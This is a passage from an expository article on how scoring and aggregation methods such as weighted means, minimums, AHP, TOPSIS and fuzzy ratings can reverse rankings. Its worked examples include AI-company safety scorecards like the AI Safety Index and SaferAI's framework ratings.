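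The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings alone. Averaging probabilities uses more information. The order of X and Y then depends only on the probabilities that experts give to X and Y, so adding Z cannot reverse it as long as those probabilities stay the same. However, averaging assumes that one expert's numbers mean the same as another's. This is reasonable for a 10% chance of a clearly defined event, but less so for words such as "severe", which two experts may apply to quite different harms.

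### Multiplying scores

Many risk registers rank risks by the product of two scores, likelihood and severity, each from 1 to 5. A risk with likelihood 2 and severity 5 scores 10, so it ranks above one with likelihood 3 and severity 3, which scores 9.

The numbers 1 to 5 are ordinal and show only which level is higher, not by how much. The labels 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 would put the levels in the same order. With these labels, the first risk scores 2 × 6 = 12 and the second 4 × 4 = 16, so the second now ranks higher although neither risk has changed. Adding the scores instead of multiplying them doesn't solve the problem. The first risk leads by 7 to 6 with the original labels, but the two tie at 8 with the new ones.

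Only some pairs of risks keep the same order whatever positive, increasing numbers are assigned to the levels. For example, a risk at level 4 for both likelihood and severity always ranks above one at level 3 for both. When one risk is more likely and the other more severe, which is usually when a decision-maker needs help, their order depends on the numbers chosen.

*Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, ranked research directions by this kind of product, multiplying average importance by average tractability (how easy it is to make progress) for a maximum score of 25. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents scored 4.67 × 4.22 = 19.70, with nine raters. Evaluations of AI's cyber capabilities scored 4.50 × 4.25 = 19.13, with four raters. If one of those four had rated importance one point higher, the second score would have been 20.19, reversing the order.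 A difference of half a point on this scale is too small to guide funding, even setting aside the separate problem of how the labels are chosen.

Multiplying likelihood by severity makes sense when the numbers are real quantities. Suppose likelihood levels 2 and 3 stand for probabilities of 0.1% and 1%, and severity levels 3 and 5 stand for losses of $10 million and $1 trillion. The risk that scored 10 (likelihood 2, severity 5) then has an expected loss of $1 billion, and the one that scored 9 (likelihood 3, severity 3) has an expected loss of $100,000. The first expected loss is 10,000 times the second, although the scores are almost equal.

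## Scorecards and indices: weights, averages and minimums

Multiplying likelihood by severity combines two ratings. A scorecard of AI companies may combine dozens, and the result is usually one grade per company.

Scorecard designers choose the criteria, have raters score each one, and convert the scores to a common scale so that letter grades and percentages, for example, can be added together. They then give each criterion a weight and use a formula to combine the weighted scores. If there are several raters, the formula must also combine their scores, either on each criterion or after calculating each rater's total. Finally, the designers often convert the total into a letter grade or a rank.

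The most common formula is the weighted mean. If $x_j$ is the score on criterion $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1, the total is

$$S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_mx_m$$

This rule is compensatory, meaning that a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. The geometric mean, $x_1^{w_1} \times \dots \times x_m^{w_m}$, allows less compensation, and the minimum allows none. Suppose company A scores 90, 90 and 20 on three equally weighted criteria, and company B scores 60 on all three.

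| Rule | Company A | Company B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 66.7 | 60 | A |
| Geometric mean | 54.5 | 60 | B |
| Minimum | 20 | 60 | B |

If A's third score dropped to zero, A would still tie with B on the mean. To tie on the geometric mean, A needs a third score of about 27, and on the minimum it needs 60.

Changing the weights can also reverse the order. If the third criterion has weight $w$ and the other two share the rest, A's mean is $90 - 70w$, which is below 60 when $w$ is above 43%.

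A scorecard also needs a rule for missing scores. Suppose company C scores 60 on two criteria and discloses nothing about the third. Its mean is 60 if the scorecard skips the missing score and 40 if it counts the missing score as zero. The first rule rewards companies for hiding their weak areas, while the second penalizes a company that does good work without publishing it.

### When a strong area should make up for a weak one

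Whether A or B is safer depends on how the three areas work together. Suppose each score is the percentage of attacks that a safeguard stops, and the safeguards fail independently.

| How attacks happen | Succeed against A | Succeed against B | Safer company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers choose one safeguard and need to beat only that one | 80% | 40% | B |
| Each attack meets one safeguard at random | 33% | 40% | A |
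| Each attack must beat all three safeguards | 0.8% | 6.4% | A |

The minimum is suitable when attackers can look for the weakest safeguard, and the mean is suitable when attacks hit safeguards at random. When an attack has to beat every safeguard, even the mean understates A's advantage, because A's two strong safeguards almost entirely make up for its weak one.

If a company filters its chatbot's answers well but stores the model insecurely, the filters can't make up for the poor security, because a thief who copies the model can run it without them. But two filters on the same chatbot can make up for each other's weaknesses, because one may catch what the other misses. A scorecard could therefore average the scores within each group of overlapping safeguards, then take the minimum of those averages.

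Another option is to set a floor for every criterion and rank only the companies that clear it. With a floor of 30, A fails and B wins, but with a floor of 15, both pass and A ranks first because its mean is higher, so the level of the floor matters as much as any weight.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-known company scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its fourth edition, from July 2026, grades nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators. Seven experts in AI research and governance reviewed evidence gathered up to June 3, mostly from public sources. Each reviewer gave each company one letter grade per domain and decided how much each indicator should count, although Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the reviewers as assigning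 grades "across 37 indicators".

The institute converts the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores.

| Company | Score | Published grade | Grade if rounded to the nearest | Lowest domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
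| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Judging from the published grades, the index rounds down, so a company needs 2.3 for a C+ and 0.7 for a D-. One of its key findings is that three companies fail, one each from the US, China and Europe. If scores were rounded to the nearest grade, only Mistral would fail. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 cutoff, and the index gives it a C in the results table but a C+ in the text.

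The number assigned to an F also matters, because so many companies got one. Neighboring grades are otherwise 0.3 or 0.4 points apart, but an F is 0.7 below a D-. If one reviewer gives an F and another gives a D+, the average is therefore 0.65, lower than the 0.7 a company gets when both give a D-. If an F counted as 0.3, in line with the other steps, the F and D+ would average 0.8, higher than two D- grades.

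The six domains have equal weight but contain different numbers of indicators. If a reviewer weights the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four existential safety indicators (which cover preparation for extreme risks from future AI) accounts for 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten information sharing indicators accounts for 1.7%.

Even so, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rank above the other six companies under any weights. Google DeepMind has a higher grade than each of the six in every domain, and Anthropic and OpenAI do at least as well as Google DeepMind in every domain. The three would therefore also stay ahead under the geometric mean and the minimum.

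Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is also fairly secure. OpenAI scores higher only on risk assessment, although both have a C+ there. With the other five domains weighted equally, OpenAI would come first only if risk assessment had more than half of the total weight. Meta's fourth place is less secure because Z.ai does better on current harms, but Z.ai would move ahead only if that domain had well over a third of the weight.

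Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are practically tied. If one of seven reviewers had raised Alibaba from an F to a D- in one domain, its overall score would have risen by 0.7/42, or about 0.017, enough to pass Z.ai. Averaging the published domain letters already puts Alibaba ahead, 0.68 to 0.57, because an F can stand for any score from 0 to just under 0.7.

The Future of Life Institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so nobody outside the project can check how closely the reviewers agreed. The choice between mean and median could matter here, as it does for probabilities. If seven reviewers gave four Ds, a C, a B and an A, the mean would be 1.86, a C-, and the median would be a D.

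Not every reviewer graded every domain, which complicates comparisons between domains. Existential safety has the lowest grades in the index, with nothing above a D+, but this could be partly because its reviewers were stricter. Stricter reviewers would lower every company's grade in that domain, so this problem affects the ranking of companies less.

Missing information counts against a company in several ways. Answering the institute's survey is an information-sharing indicator, and five of the nine companies answered it. Elsewhere, the reviewers decided for themselves how to interpret missing information. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to take companies' official reports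 as truthful.

A company's ranking can change between editions because of changes to the scorecard as well as changes at the company. This edition added indicators on military use and major safety incidents to the current harms domain, and one new reviewer joined the panel. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, with an F for current harms. But it would need about an A in that domain to match Meta's overall score, so the new indicators can't account for the whole gap.

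### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI's ratings have a narrower scope. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, which are published policies for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

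Each criterion is scored 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A framework that doesn't mention a criterion scores 0% on it, and wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Companies that have not published a framework, such as Mistral and DeepSeek, are left out rather than scored 0%.

The criteria belong to four dimensions, each worth 25%. Within each dimension, the researchers weighted the criteria by their own view of what matters most. How well a framework covers the main risks in the literature counts for 5% of the total, while a promise not to interfere with evaluators' findings counts for about 0.2%. Some criteria use a maximum instead of an average where companies can reach the same goal in different ways. For example, a company with weak internal evaluations can still get full marks if outside experts carry out strong ones.

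Stelling and colleagues agreed on their scores through discussion. One researcher scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until little disagreement remained. Agreement between scorers can't be measured because they didn't produce independent sets of scores, but the team published the quotes and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can challenge any of them.

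One such challenge could erase Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, which is one point, 34% to 33%. OpenAI scored 25% on whether it publishes risk models for the dangers it has identified, a criterion that counts for 4% of the total. The next score up, 50%, would have added one point and tied the two companies.

Stelling and colleagues also calculate a "peer ceiling" of 51% by combining the best score any company achieved on each criterion. They take the gap between this ceiling and the median company's score of 18% as a sign that companies could improve a great deal by copying each other. That is reasonable for each commitment separately, but no company has yet shown that it can keep all of them at once.

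### The same ratings under other rules

The four dimensions have equal weights, so the overall scores are plain means. The geometric means and minimums below are new calculations from the rounded dimension scores.

| Company | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.3% | 32.4% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33.3% | 33.0% | 28% |
| G42 | 24.3% | 23.0% | 17% |
| Meta | 21.3% | 20.8% | 15% |
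| Google DeepMind | 20.3% | 19.2% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 18.0% | 15.7% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18.0% | 17.3% | 11% |
| xAI | 16.0% | 13.9% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 15.5% | 14.9% | 11% |
| Magic | 11.0% | 10.8% | 8% |
| Naver | 9.8% | 9.0% | 7% |
| Cohere | 7.8% | 7.4% | 5% |

OpenAI overtakes Anthropic under both of the other rules. Anthropic scores much higher on risk governance (49% against 35%) and slightly higher on risk treatment, but OpenAI's scores are more even across the four dimensions. An appendix to the paper gives slightly different dimension scores for several companies, and OpenAI still comes first under both rules with those scores.

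Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top two places under every rule, followed by G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, and then Meta. Google DeepMind is always fifth, though it ties with Amazon and NVIDIA on the minimum. The bottom half is less stable. For example, xAI is eighth on the mean but joint last with Cohere on the minimum, because it scored only 5% for risk treatment.

The order of the top two also depends on the weight of governance. OpenAI would lead if governance counted for less than about 19% of the score instead of 25%, with the other three dimensions sharing the rest equally. Without governance, G42 would drop from third to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the paper discloses, so the weight of governance deserves particular scrutiny.

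Equal weights do not give the dimensions equal influence. Scores for governance run from 7% to 49%, but those for risk analysis and evaluation only from 5% to 28%, so governance has more effect on the gaps between companies' overall scores. A common remedy is to rescale each dimension so that the lowest company gets 0 and the highest gets 100. This puts OpenAI first with 90, ahead of Anthropic with 86, although the weights are still equal. But the rescaled scores depend on which companies are on the list, so adding a very weak or very strong one can change the order of the others.

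The geometric mean and the minimum are also sensitive to how finely the scorecard divides its subject. All twelve companies scored 0% on the criterion for expressing their risk tolerance fully in numbers, so both rules would give every company zero if applied to the 65 criteria. They are usable on the four dimensions only because averaging has already combined the zeros with higher scores. For example, G42 has the second-highest governance score, 38%, despite scoring 0% for oversight by the board or a similar body.

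Scorecards can differ for reasons unrelated to the formula. In SaferAI's scorecard, Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the AI Safety Index and another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, both put Google DeepMind well ahead. The main reason is that SaferAI assesses only the frameworks, where Meta makes firmer commitments, whereas the other two also count research and other practices.

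Results can also depend on who does the rating and when. The AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators for its safety-framework domain, and SaferAI supplied much of the evidence. The index's reviewers nevertheless gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The difference from SaferAI's ratings may come from the reviewers' judgment, the newer frameworks they assessed, or both.

### Varying the weights at random

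Changing one weight at a time can miss combinations that matter. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) applies a more systematic method to the Global AI Index, a ranking of 62 countries by AI capacity published by the news organisation Tortoise Media. The 2023 edition scores each country with a weighted sum of seven dimensions: research (26%), commercial ventures (24%), talent (15%), development (14%), infrastructure (11%), operating environment (6%) and government strategy (4%).

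Campello and colleagues used stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, which draws a random weight for each dimension and ranks the countries with those weights. It repeats this many times and records how often each country lands in each position. They also counted how often each country ranked above each of the others, and built a new ranking from these pairwise wins, treating the ranking from each set of weights as one ballot.

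| Position | Published ranking | Ranking from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | USA | USA |
| 2 | China | China |
| 3 | Singapore | Singapore |
| 4 | UK | South Korea |
| 5 | Canada | Germany |
| 6 | South Korea | Canada |
| 7 | Israel | UK |
| 8 | Germany | Finland |
| 9 | Switzerland | Japan |
| 10 | Finland | Netherlands |

The top three stay the same. The UK falls from fourth to seventh, Germany rises from eighth to fifth, and Israel and Switzerland drop out of the top ten. Across all 62 countries, about 30% of pairs change order.

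Some rankings depend on tiny differences in the weights. Raising the infrastructure weight from 0.11 to 0.12 and cutting the operating environment weight from 0.06 to 0.05 is enough to swap Canada and South Korea between fifth and sixth place, so their order means little.

Drawing weights at random can change an index's priorities. When the weights for all seven dimensions are drawn from the same range, each averages one seventh, or about 14%. On average, the simulation therefore cuts the weight on research from 26% to 14% and raises the weight on government strategy from 4% to 14%. The UK's fall may largely reflect that shift in priorities. Campello and colleagues call their ranking more robust than the published one because it is closer to the simulated rankings, but they built it from those simulations, so it was bound to fit them well.

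Campello and colleagues also varied the weights while keeping their order, so that research always counted most and government strategy least. This is a fairer test of a particular index because it checks whether the ranking depends on the exact weights without replacing the index's priorities.

### Counting the same strength twice

Campello and colleagues point out that a weighted sum can also count the same thing more than once. Countries that score well on research tend to score well on commercial ventures (a correlation of 0.86) and on development (0.85), so these dimensions may partly measure the same thing.

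Their remedy is the Choquet integral, a formula that includes interactions between criteria. For two equally weighted criteria $x$ and $y$ and an interaction $I$ between −1 and 1, it reduces to

$$S = (1-|I|)\,\frac{x+y}{2} + |I| \times \begin{cases} \min(x,y) & \text{if } I > 0 \\ \max(x,y) & \text{if } I < 0 \end{cases}$$

With no interaction, this is the plain mean. A positive interaction moves the score toward the minimum because the criteria complement each other, and a negative one moves it toward the maximum because they overlap. Scores of 90 and 20 give 55 with no interaction, 41 with an interaction of 0.4 and 69 with −0.4. With this formula, a scorecard can allow compensation between some criteria and limit it between others.

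Campello and colleagues kept Tortoise's weights and used the correlations to set the interactions. In the version they consider fairer, Canada swapped places with South Korea, Israel swapped places with Germany, and the rest of the top ten stayed the same. Setting the interactions another way moved South Korea up to fourth and replaced Finland with India in the top ten.

However, a correlation alone doesn't prove double counting. Good research and successful companies may go together because one helps produce the other, and a country may still need both. Two company safeguards could be strongly correlated because careful companies adopt both, even if they protect against different attacks. The correction makes sense when two criteria measure the same thing, and deciding whether they do requires a judgment about what they mean.

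### Are the weights arbitrary?

A common objection to scorecards is that no fact makes governance worth 25% or research worth 26%, so the ranking reflects the organisers' preferences. The usual reply is that publishing the weights makes those preferences visible. A reader who cares more about another criterion can change the weights and recalculate.

If a scorecard doesn't set weights, whoever combines the grades has to. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, leave their criteria unweighted but acknowledge that the criteria are unlikely to be equally important. Anyone who averages the resulting grades weights the criteria equally. The AI Safety Index leaves the weighting of indicators to its reviewers. That lets a specialist give more weight to a serious failing that a fixed formula would underrate, but readers can't see the weights or check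 whether two reviewers used similar ones.

The reply works only if the weights express priorities. Tortoise reduced the weights of indicators with incomplete data because it had less confidence in them. This is sensible, but it means that a low weight can reflect poor data on something important. Published weights also cannot settle whether criteria should offset each other at all. Someone who thinks that good transparency cannot make up for a missing plan to control advanced AI has no reason to accept a weighted mean, whatever the weights.

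Organisers can at least make the weights depend less on their own judgement. They can ask a panel to compare criteria in pairs and derive weights from the answers, or collect weights from several groups and publish a ranking for each. They can also state how much a weight would have to change to alter the ranking.

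## Multi-criteria methods: AHP, TOPSIS and fuzzy operators

The Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, derives a scorecard's weights from pairwise comparisons, in which experts judge which of two criteria matters more and how many times more. Another popular method, TOPSIS, ranks options by their distance from hypothetical best and worst options. Both have fuzzy versions, in which experts answer with ranges instead of single numbers.

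### How AHP calculates weights

AHP splits a decision into a goal, the criteria for meeting it, and the options. For every pair of criteria, an expert rates how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The opposite comparison is the reciprocal, so if security is 3 times as important as testing, testing is 1/3 as important as security. With $n$ criteria, this takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons.

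Suppose an expert considers security 3 times as important as testing and 5 times as important as transparency, and testing twice as important as transparency. A simple way to get weights is to put these comparisons in a matrix, take the geometric mean of each row, and rescale the results to add up to 100%.

| | Security | Testing | Transparency | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
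| Security | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 65% |
| Testing | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 23% |
| Transparency | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.46 | 12% |

Saaty's own method looks for weights $w$ that come back multiplied by a constant when we multiply them by the table of comparisons $C$:

$$Cw = \lambda w$$

Such a $w$ is called an eigenvector, and AHP uses the one with the largest $\lambda$. With three criteria, this always gives the same weights as the geometric mean, but with four or more the weights can differ if the expert's answers aren't perfectly consistent.

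The answers in the table are almost consistent. If security is 3 times as important as testing, and testing is twice as important as transparency, then security should be 6 times as important as transparency, but the expert answered 5. AHP measures inconsistency with a consistency ratio, which is $(\lambda - n)/(n-1)$ divided by its average value for random answers. The usual limit is 0.1, and this expert's ratio is about 0.003. If the expert had called transparency twice as important as security, the ratio would have been above 0.6, and the analyst would normally ask the expert to reconsider.

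Consistent answers can still give the wrong weights. *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified* (Kazibudzki, 2022) gives an example in which the true weights of four items are 35%, 25%, 25% and 15%. An expert who knows these weights exactly, but has to round each comparison to the AHP scale, gives perfectly consistent answers. The resulting weights are 28.6% for each of the first three items and 14.3% for the last, so the first item is now tied with the second and third.

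The choice between the eigenvector and the geometric mean can also change a ranking. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, examined a NASA exercise in which astronauts compared 20 features of a planned space station in pairs, marking only which of the two mattered more. NASA entered each preference as a 2. For six of the features, the eigenvector ranks trash removal just above a room table, by 0.163 to 0.162. Entering the same preferences as 6s puts the table ahead, by 0.147 to 0.137.

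The geometric mean gives these two features equal weight, whatever number represents a preference. Mazurek and Calvo prove that strengthening all preferences equally never changes the geometric mean's ranking, because raising every entry to the power $k$ raises every weight to the power $k$. Their example is less damaging to the eigenvector method than it looks, because the order flips between 3 and 4, and at 4 the consistency ratio is already about 0.35, so the usual check would have rejected the answers.

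Once the criteria have weights, the experts compare the options under each criterion in the same way. AHP rescales each set of scores to sum to 1, multiplies the scores by the criterion's weight and adds up the results for each option.

### Merging a group's comparisons

Suppose one expert considers security 4 times as important as transparency, and another considers it a quarter as important. The arithmetic mean of 4 and 1/4 is 2.125, which makes security about twice as important. If we ask about transparency compared with security, the answers become 1/4 and 4, and the same mean makes transparency about twice as important. The geometric mean gives 1 in both directions. It always keeps the two directions consistent, because the geometric mean of the reciprocals is the reciprocal of the geometric mean:

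$$\left(\frac{1}{a_1} \times \dots \times \frac{1}{a_K}\right)^{1/K} = \frac{1}{\left(a_1 \times \dots \times a_K\right)^{1/K}}$$

This mistake occurs in published work. In *An Improved Fuzzy AHP–TOPSIS Framework for Functional Requirements Selection and Rank-Reversal Mitigation*, Ibrahim, Boukari and Alaramma (2026) asked four judges to compare criteria for choosing software features. The judges' central answers for security against performance were 7, 5, 1/5 and 1. The arithmetic mean makes security 3.3 times as important as performance, but the merged table also makes performance 1.59 times as important as security. The geometric mean would have given 1.63 for security against performance and the reciprocal, 0.61, for performance against security.

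If the analyst also uses geometric means for the weights, merging the experts' comparisons and then deriving weights gives the same result as deriving each expert's weights and then merging them, as long as the rescaling to 100% comes last. This is because everything before the rescaling is multiplication, as with the geometric mean of probabilities in a chain of steps.

However, merging can hide inconsistent answers. Suppose one expert says that X is 3 times as important as Y, Y is 3 times as important as Z, and Z is 3 times as important as X, while a colleague says the opposite on every pair. Each expert's answers are circular, but the merged table contains only ones, so it passes the consistency check perfectly and gives all three criteria equal weight. Analysts should therefore check each expert's answers before merging them.

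### Adding a copy of the winner

The best-known objection to AHP comes from an example that Valerie Belton and Tony Gear published in 1983. They start with three equally important criteria and three options, A, B and C. They then add a fourth option, D, with the same scores as B.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Total without D | Total with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
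| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| D | 9 | 1 | 9 | | 0.29 |

Without D, the scores on criterion 1 add up to 11, so A's share is 1/11 and B's is 9/11. A's average share across the three criteria is (1/11 + 9/11 + 8/18)/3, or 0.45. With D, the scores on criterion 1 add up to 20, and B's share falls from 9/11 to 9/20. On criterion 2, where A is strong and D is weak, the sum rises only from 11 to 12, so A's share falls only from 9/11 to 9/12. Adding D makes each point on criterion 1 worth much less and each point on criterion 2 only slightly less, although the official weights are still equal.

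If A were a liability law for AI developers and B a licensing scheme, someone could make the liability law rank first by proposing a second, identical licensing scheme.

A new option can change the ranking even if it isn't a copy of an existing one. In an example from Schoner (1991), in *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP*, options A and B tie at 0.5 each. Adding a third option, which is worse than B on one criterion and equal to it on the other, puts A ahead of B by 0.38 to 0.35. Fedrizzi, Giove and Predella call rank reversal the best-known drawback of AHP and point out that it violates the principle that irrelevant options shouldn't affect the order of the others.

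### Is the reversal legitimate?

*The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2018) traces the dispute to a series of articles in the 1980s, with Belton and Gear on one side and Saaty and Luis Vargas on the other. Saaty and Vargas argued that a new option can change the context of a decision, so the ranking of the existing options may rightly change. A standard illustration is a diner who prefers salmon to steak but orders steak because an unknown cook is less likely to ruin steak than salmon. After learning that the restaurant also serves frogs' legs, the diner concludes that the chef must be good and switches to salmon.

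Schoner agrees that the diner is reasonable, but replies that the diner learned something about the salmon from the offer of frogs' legs, and so would still want salmon if the kitchen ran out of them. In Belton and Gear's example, nobody learns anything about A or B, and withdrawing D puts B back in first place. A good way to tell a change of mind from an artefact of the formula is to ask whether the new order would remain if the new option were withdrawn.

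Another defence is that scarcity adds value, so adding a copy of B makes B worth less. Schoner answers that if scarcity matters, it should be a separate criterion. Different options can also score the same. Someone who prefers tennis to golf overall may discover hiking and rate it exactly like tennis on enjoyment and exercise. AHP may then rank golf first, even though this person prefers both tennis and hiking to golf.

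Kazibudzki instead argues that AHP's results are only uncertain estimates, so examples that treat them as exact prove nothing. This is a fair caution about the original scores of 0.47 and 0.45, which are close, but it does not explain the reversal. The reversal occurs even if every score is exactly right, and it puts A ahead by 0.37 to 0.29.

### Repairs

Several changes to the formula keep B ahead when D is added. The figures below show the results of these changes in Belton and Gear's example with all four options.

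| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AHP | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Divide each score by the best score on the criterion | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adjust the criterion weights for the new option | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Multiply the scores and take the cube root | 4.16 | 4.33 |

Dividing by the best score is now usually called the ideal mode, and Wang and Triantaphyllou (2008) credit it to Belton and Gear. Adding a copy of an existing option can't change the order, because the best scores stay the same, but adding an option that sets a new best score can. Suppose we add option E instead of D, and E is a fifth better than B on criterion 1 and as poor as C on the others. B's score on criterion 1 drops from 1 to 0.83, and A overtakes B by 0.66 to 0.65, while E comes a distant third.

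The argument for adjusting the weights depends on what a weight means. In Schoner's example, one house's location is worth 4 times as much as its size, while another house's size is worth 2.5 times as much as its location, so there is no general answer to whether location or size matters more. A weight needs to refer to particular options, and the weights should change if the set of options does. In Belton and Gear's example, adding option D raises the total on criterion 1 from 11 to 20, so that criterion's weight should grow in the same proportion before the three weights are rescaled.

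Schoner also describes "linking pins", which avoid constant adjustment. The expert compares an option's value on one criterion with its value on another, such as the value of a particular house's location compared with that of its size. These comparisons put all the criteria on a common scale that later additions do not change, but they are harder to make than general judgments about importance.

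Adjusting the weights to correct rank reversals can also change which option wins overall. In an example from *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (Wedley and Wijnmalen, 2004), the second of two options leads the first by 0.523 to 0.477. When a third option is added, standard AHP gives the three options scores of 0.346, 0.321 and 0.333, so the first wins. With adjusted weights, the scores are 0.283, 0.311 and 0.406, and the third wins.

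Multiplying the scores makes the ratio between two options independent of all the others, so A and B stay at 4.16 to 4.33 when more options are added. But multiplication also lowers the result for options with uneven scores, as the geometric mean does on a scorecard, so it measures something somewhat different from the weighted sum. An analyst who wants strong areas to make up for weak ones should keep the sum and fix the weights.

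### Dropping a criterion that makes no difference

Wedley and Wijnmalen explain another reversal, which Finan and Hurley found in 2002. It can affect any scorecard that groups its criteria. In their example, the first group has 55% of the total weight. Within the group, a criterion on which both options score the same has 60% of the weight, and the other two criteria have 20% each. If the tied criterion is removed but the group keeps its 55%, the share of each remaining criterion rises from 20% to 50%. The options' differences on those two criteria then count for more, and the second option's lead of 0.523 to 0.477 becomes a deficit of 0.49 to 0.51.

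This can't happen with a single list of criteria, because removing one multiplies all the remaining weights by the same factor. In a grouped scorecard, the designer can prevent it by reducing the group's total weight when removing a criterion.

SaferAI's company ratings have this grouped structure. All twelve companies scored 0% on one risk-tolerance criterion. Deleting that criterion while keeping its dimension's weight at 25% would widen the gaps between companies in that dimension and could change the order of companies with close totals.

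### TOPSIS and its moving reference points

TOPSIS, which Hwang and Yoon introduced in 1981, usually starts by rescaling the scores and multiplying them by the weights. It then builds two imaginary options: an ideal one with the best score that any option achieved on each criterion, and an anti-ideal one with the worst. If an option is at distance $d^+$ from the ideal and $d^-$ from the anti-ideal, its closeness score is

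$$\text{closeness} = \frac{d^-}{d^+ + d^-}$$

Suppose three options have scores out of 100 on two equally important criteria. The scores already share a scale, so we can skip the rescaling.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Closeness without C | Closeness with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| B | 60 | 75 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| C | 10 | 70 | | 0.27 |

C is worse than B on both criteria, so it should not affect the choice between A and B. But C's 10 is the new worst score on criterion 1, which moves the anti-ideal from (60, 40) to (10, 40). A's distance from the anti-ideal grows from 30 to 80, while B's grows only from 35 to 61, and A overtakes B, which ranks first when C is excluded.

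Fixed reference points prevent this. With an ideal of 100 on both criteria and an anti-ideal of 0, B leads by 0.67 to 0.62 whether or not C is present. The analyst has to justify the two endpoints, which is easy for percentages but hard for a quantity like economic damage. The usual rescaling step also has to be replaced, because it divides each score by a total for its criterion, and that total depends on which options are included.

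Ibrahim and colleagues tested a fuzzy version of TOPSIS on 15 possible features of an examination system. When they added a sixteenth, which ranked last, the feature that had ranked first fell to ninth. Their own method, which takes its weights from fuzzy AHP, kept its top feature in first place. Adding the new feature reversed the order of 16% of the pairs under their method and 34% under the ordinary fuzzy TOPSIS.

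These percentages deserve little weight. Under the new method, all 15 closeness scores lay between 0.46 and 0.55, so tiny changes could move a feature several places. The published calculation also contains an error. Two features have identical ratings on one criterion but different distances from the ideal, 0.097 and 0.174. Correcting this would move the last-placed feature up to 13th.

### Fuzzy ratings and how to merge them

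Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets in 1965 to represent vague categories. Experts who call a risk "fairly serious" may not want to commit to exactly 5 on a scale of 1 to 9. They can instead give a fuzzy number $(l, m, u)$, such as (4, 5, 6), where $m$ is the most plausible value and $l$ and $u$ are the limits. A value's degree of fit rises linearly from 0 at $l$ to 1 at $m$, then falls linearly to 0 at $u$, so 4.5 fits (4, 5, 6) to degree 0.5.

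A panel's fuzzy ratings need a merging rule, and common ones treat disagreement very differently:

- The component-wise mean averages the experts' lower limits, their middle values and their upper limits separately.
- The minimum–mean–maximum rule takes the lowest lower limit, the mean of the middle values and the highest upper limit.
- An ordered weighted average sorts the ratings from highest to lowest and attaches weights to positions in that order instead of to experts.

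To rank the merged ratings, the analyst usually converts each one into a single number. One formula weights the three values equally, $(l + m + u)/3$, and another gives the middle value more weight, $(l + 4m + u)/6$.

Suppose three experts rate risk X at (1, 2, 3), (1, 2, 3) and (7, 8, 9), and all three rate risk Y at (4, 4.5, 5).

| Merging rule and final formula | Merged X | X | Y | Ranked higher |
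|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component-wise mean, plain centre | (3, 4, 5) | 4.00 | 4.50 | Y |
| Minimum–mean–maximum, plain centre | (1, 4, 9) | 4.67 | 4.50 | X |
| Minimum–mean–maximum, weighted centre | (1, 4, 9) | 4.33 | 4.50 | Y |
| Minimum–geometric mean–maximum, plain centre | (1, 3.17, 9) | 4.39 | 4.50 | Y |

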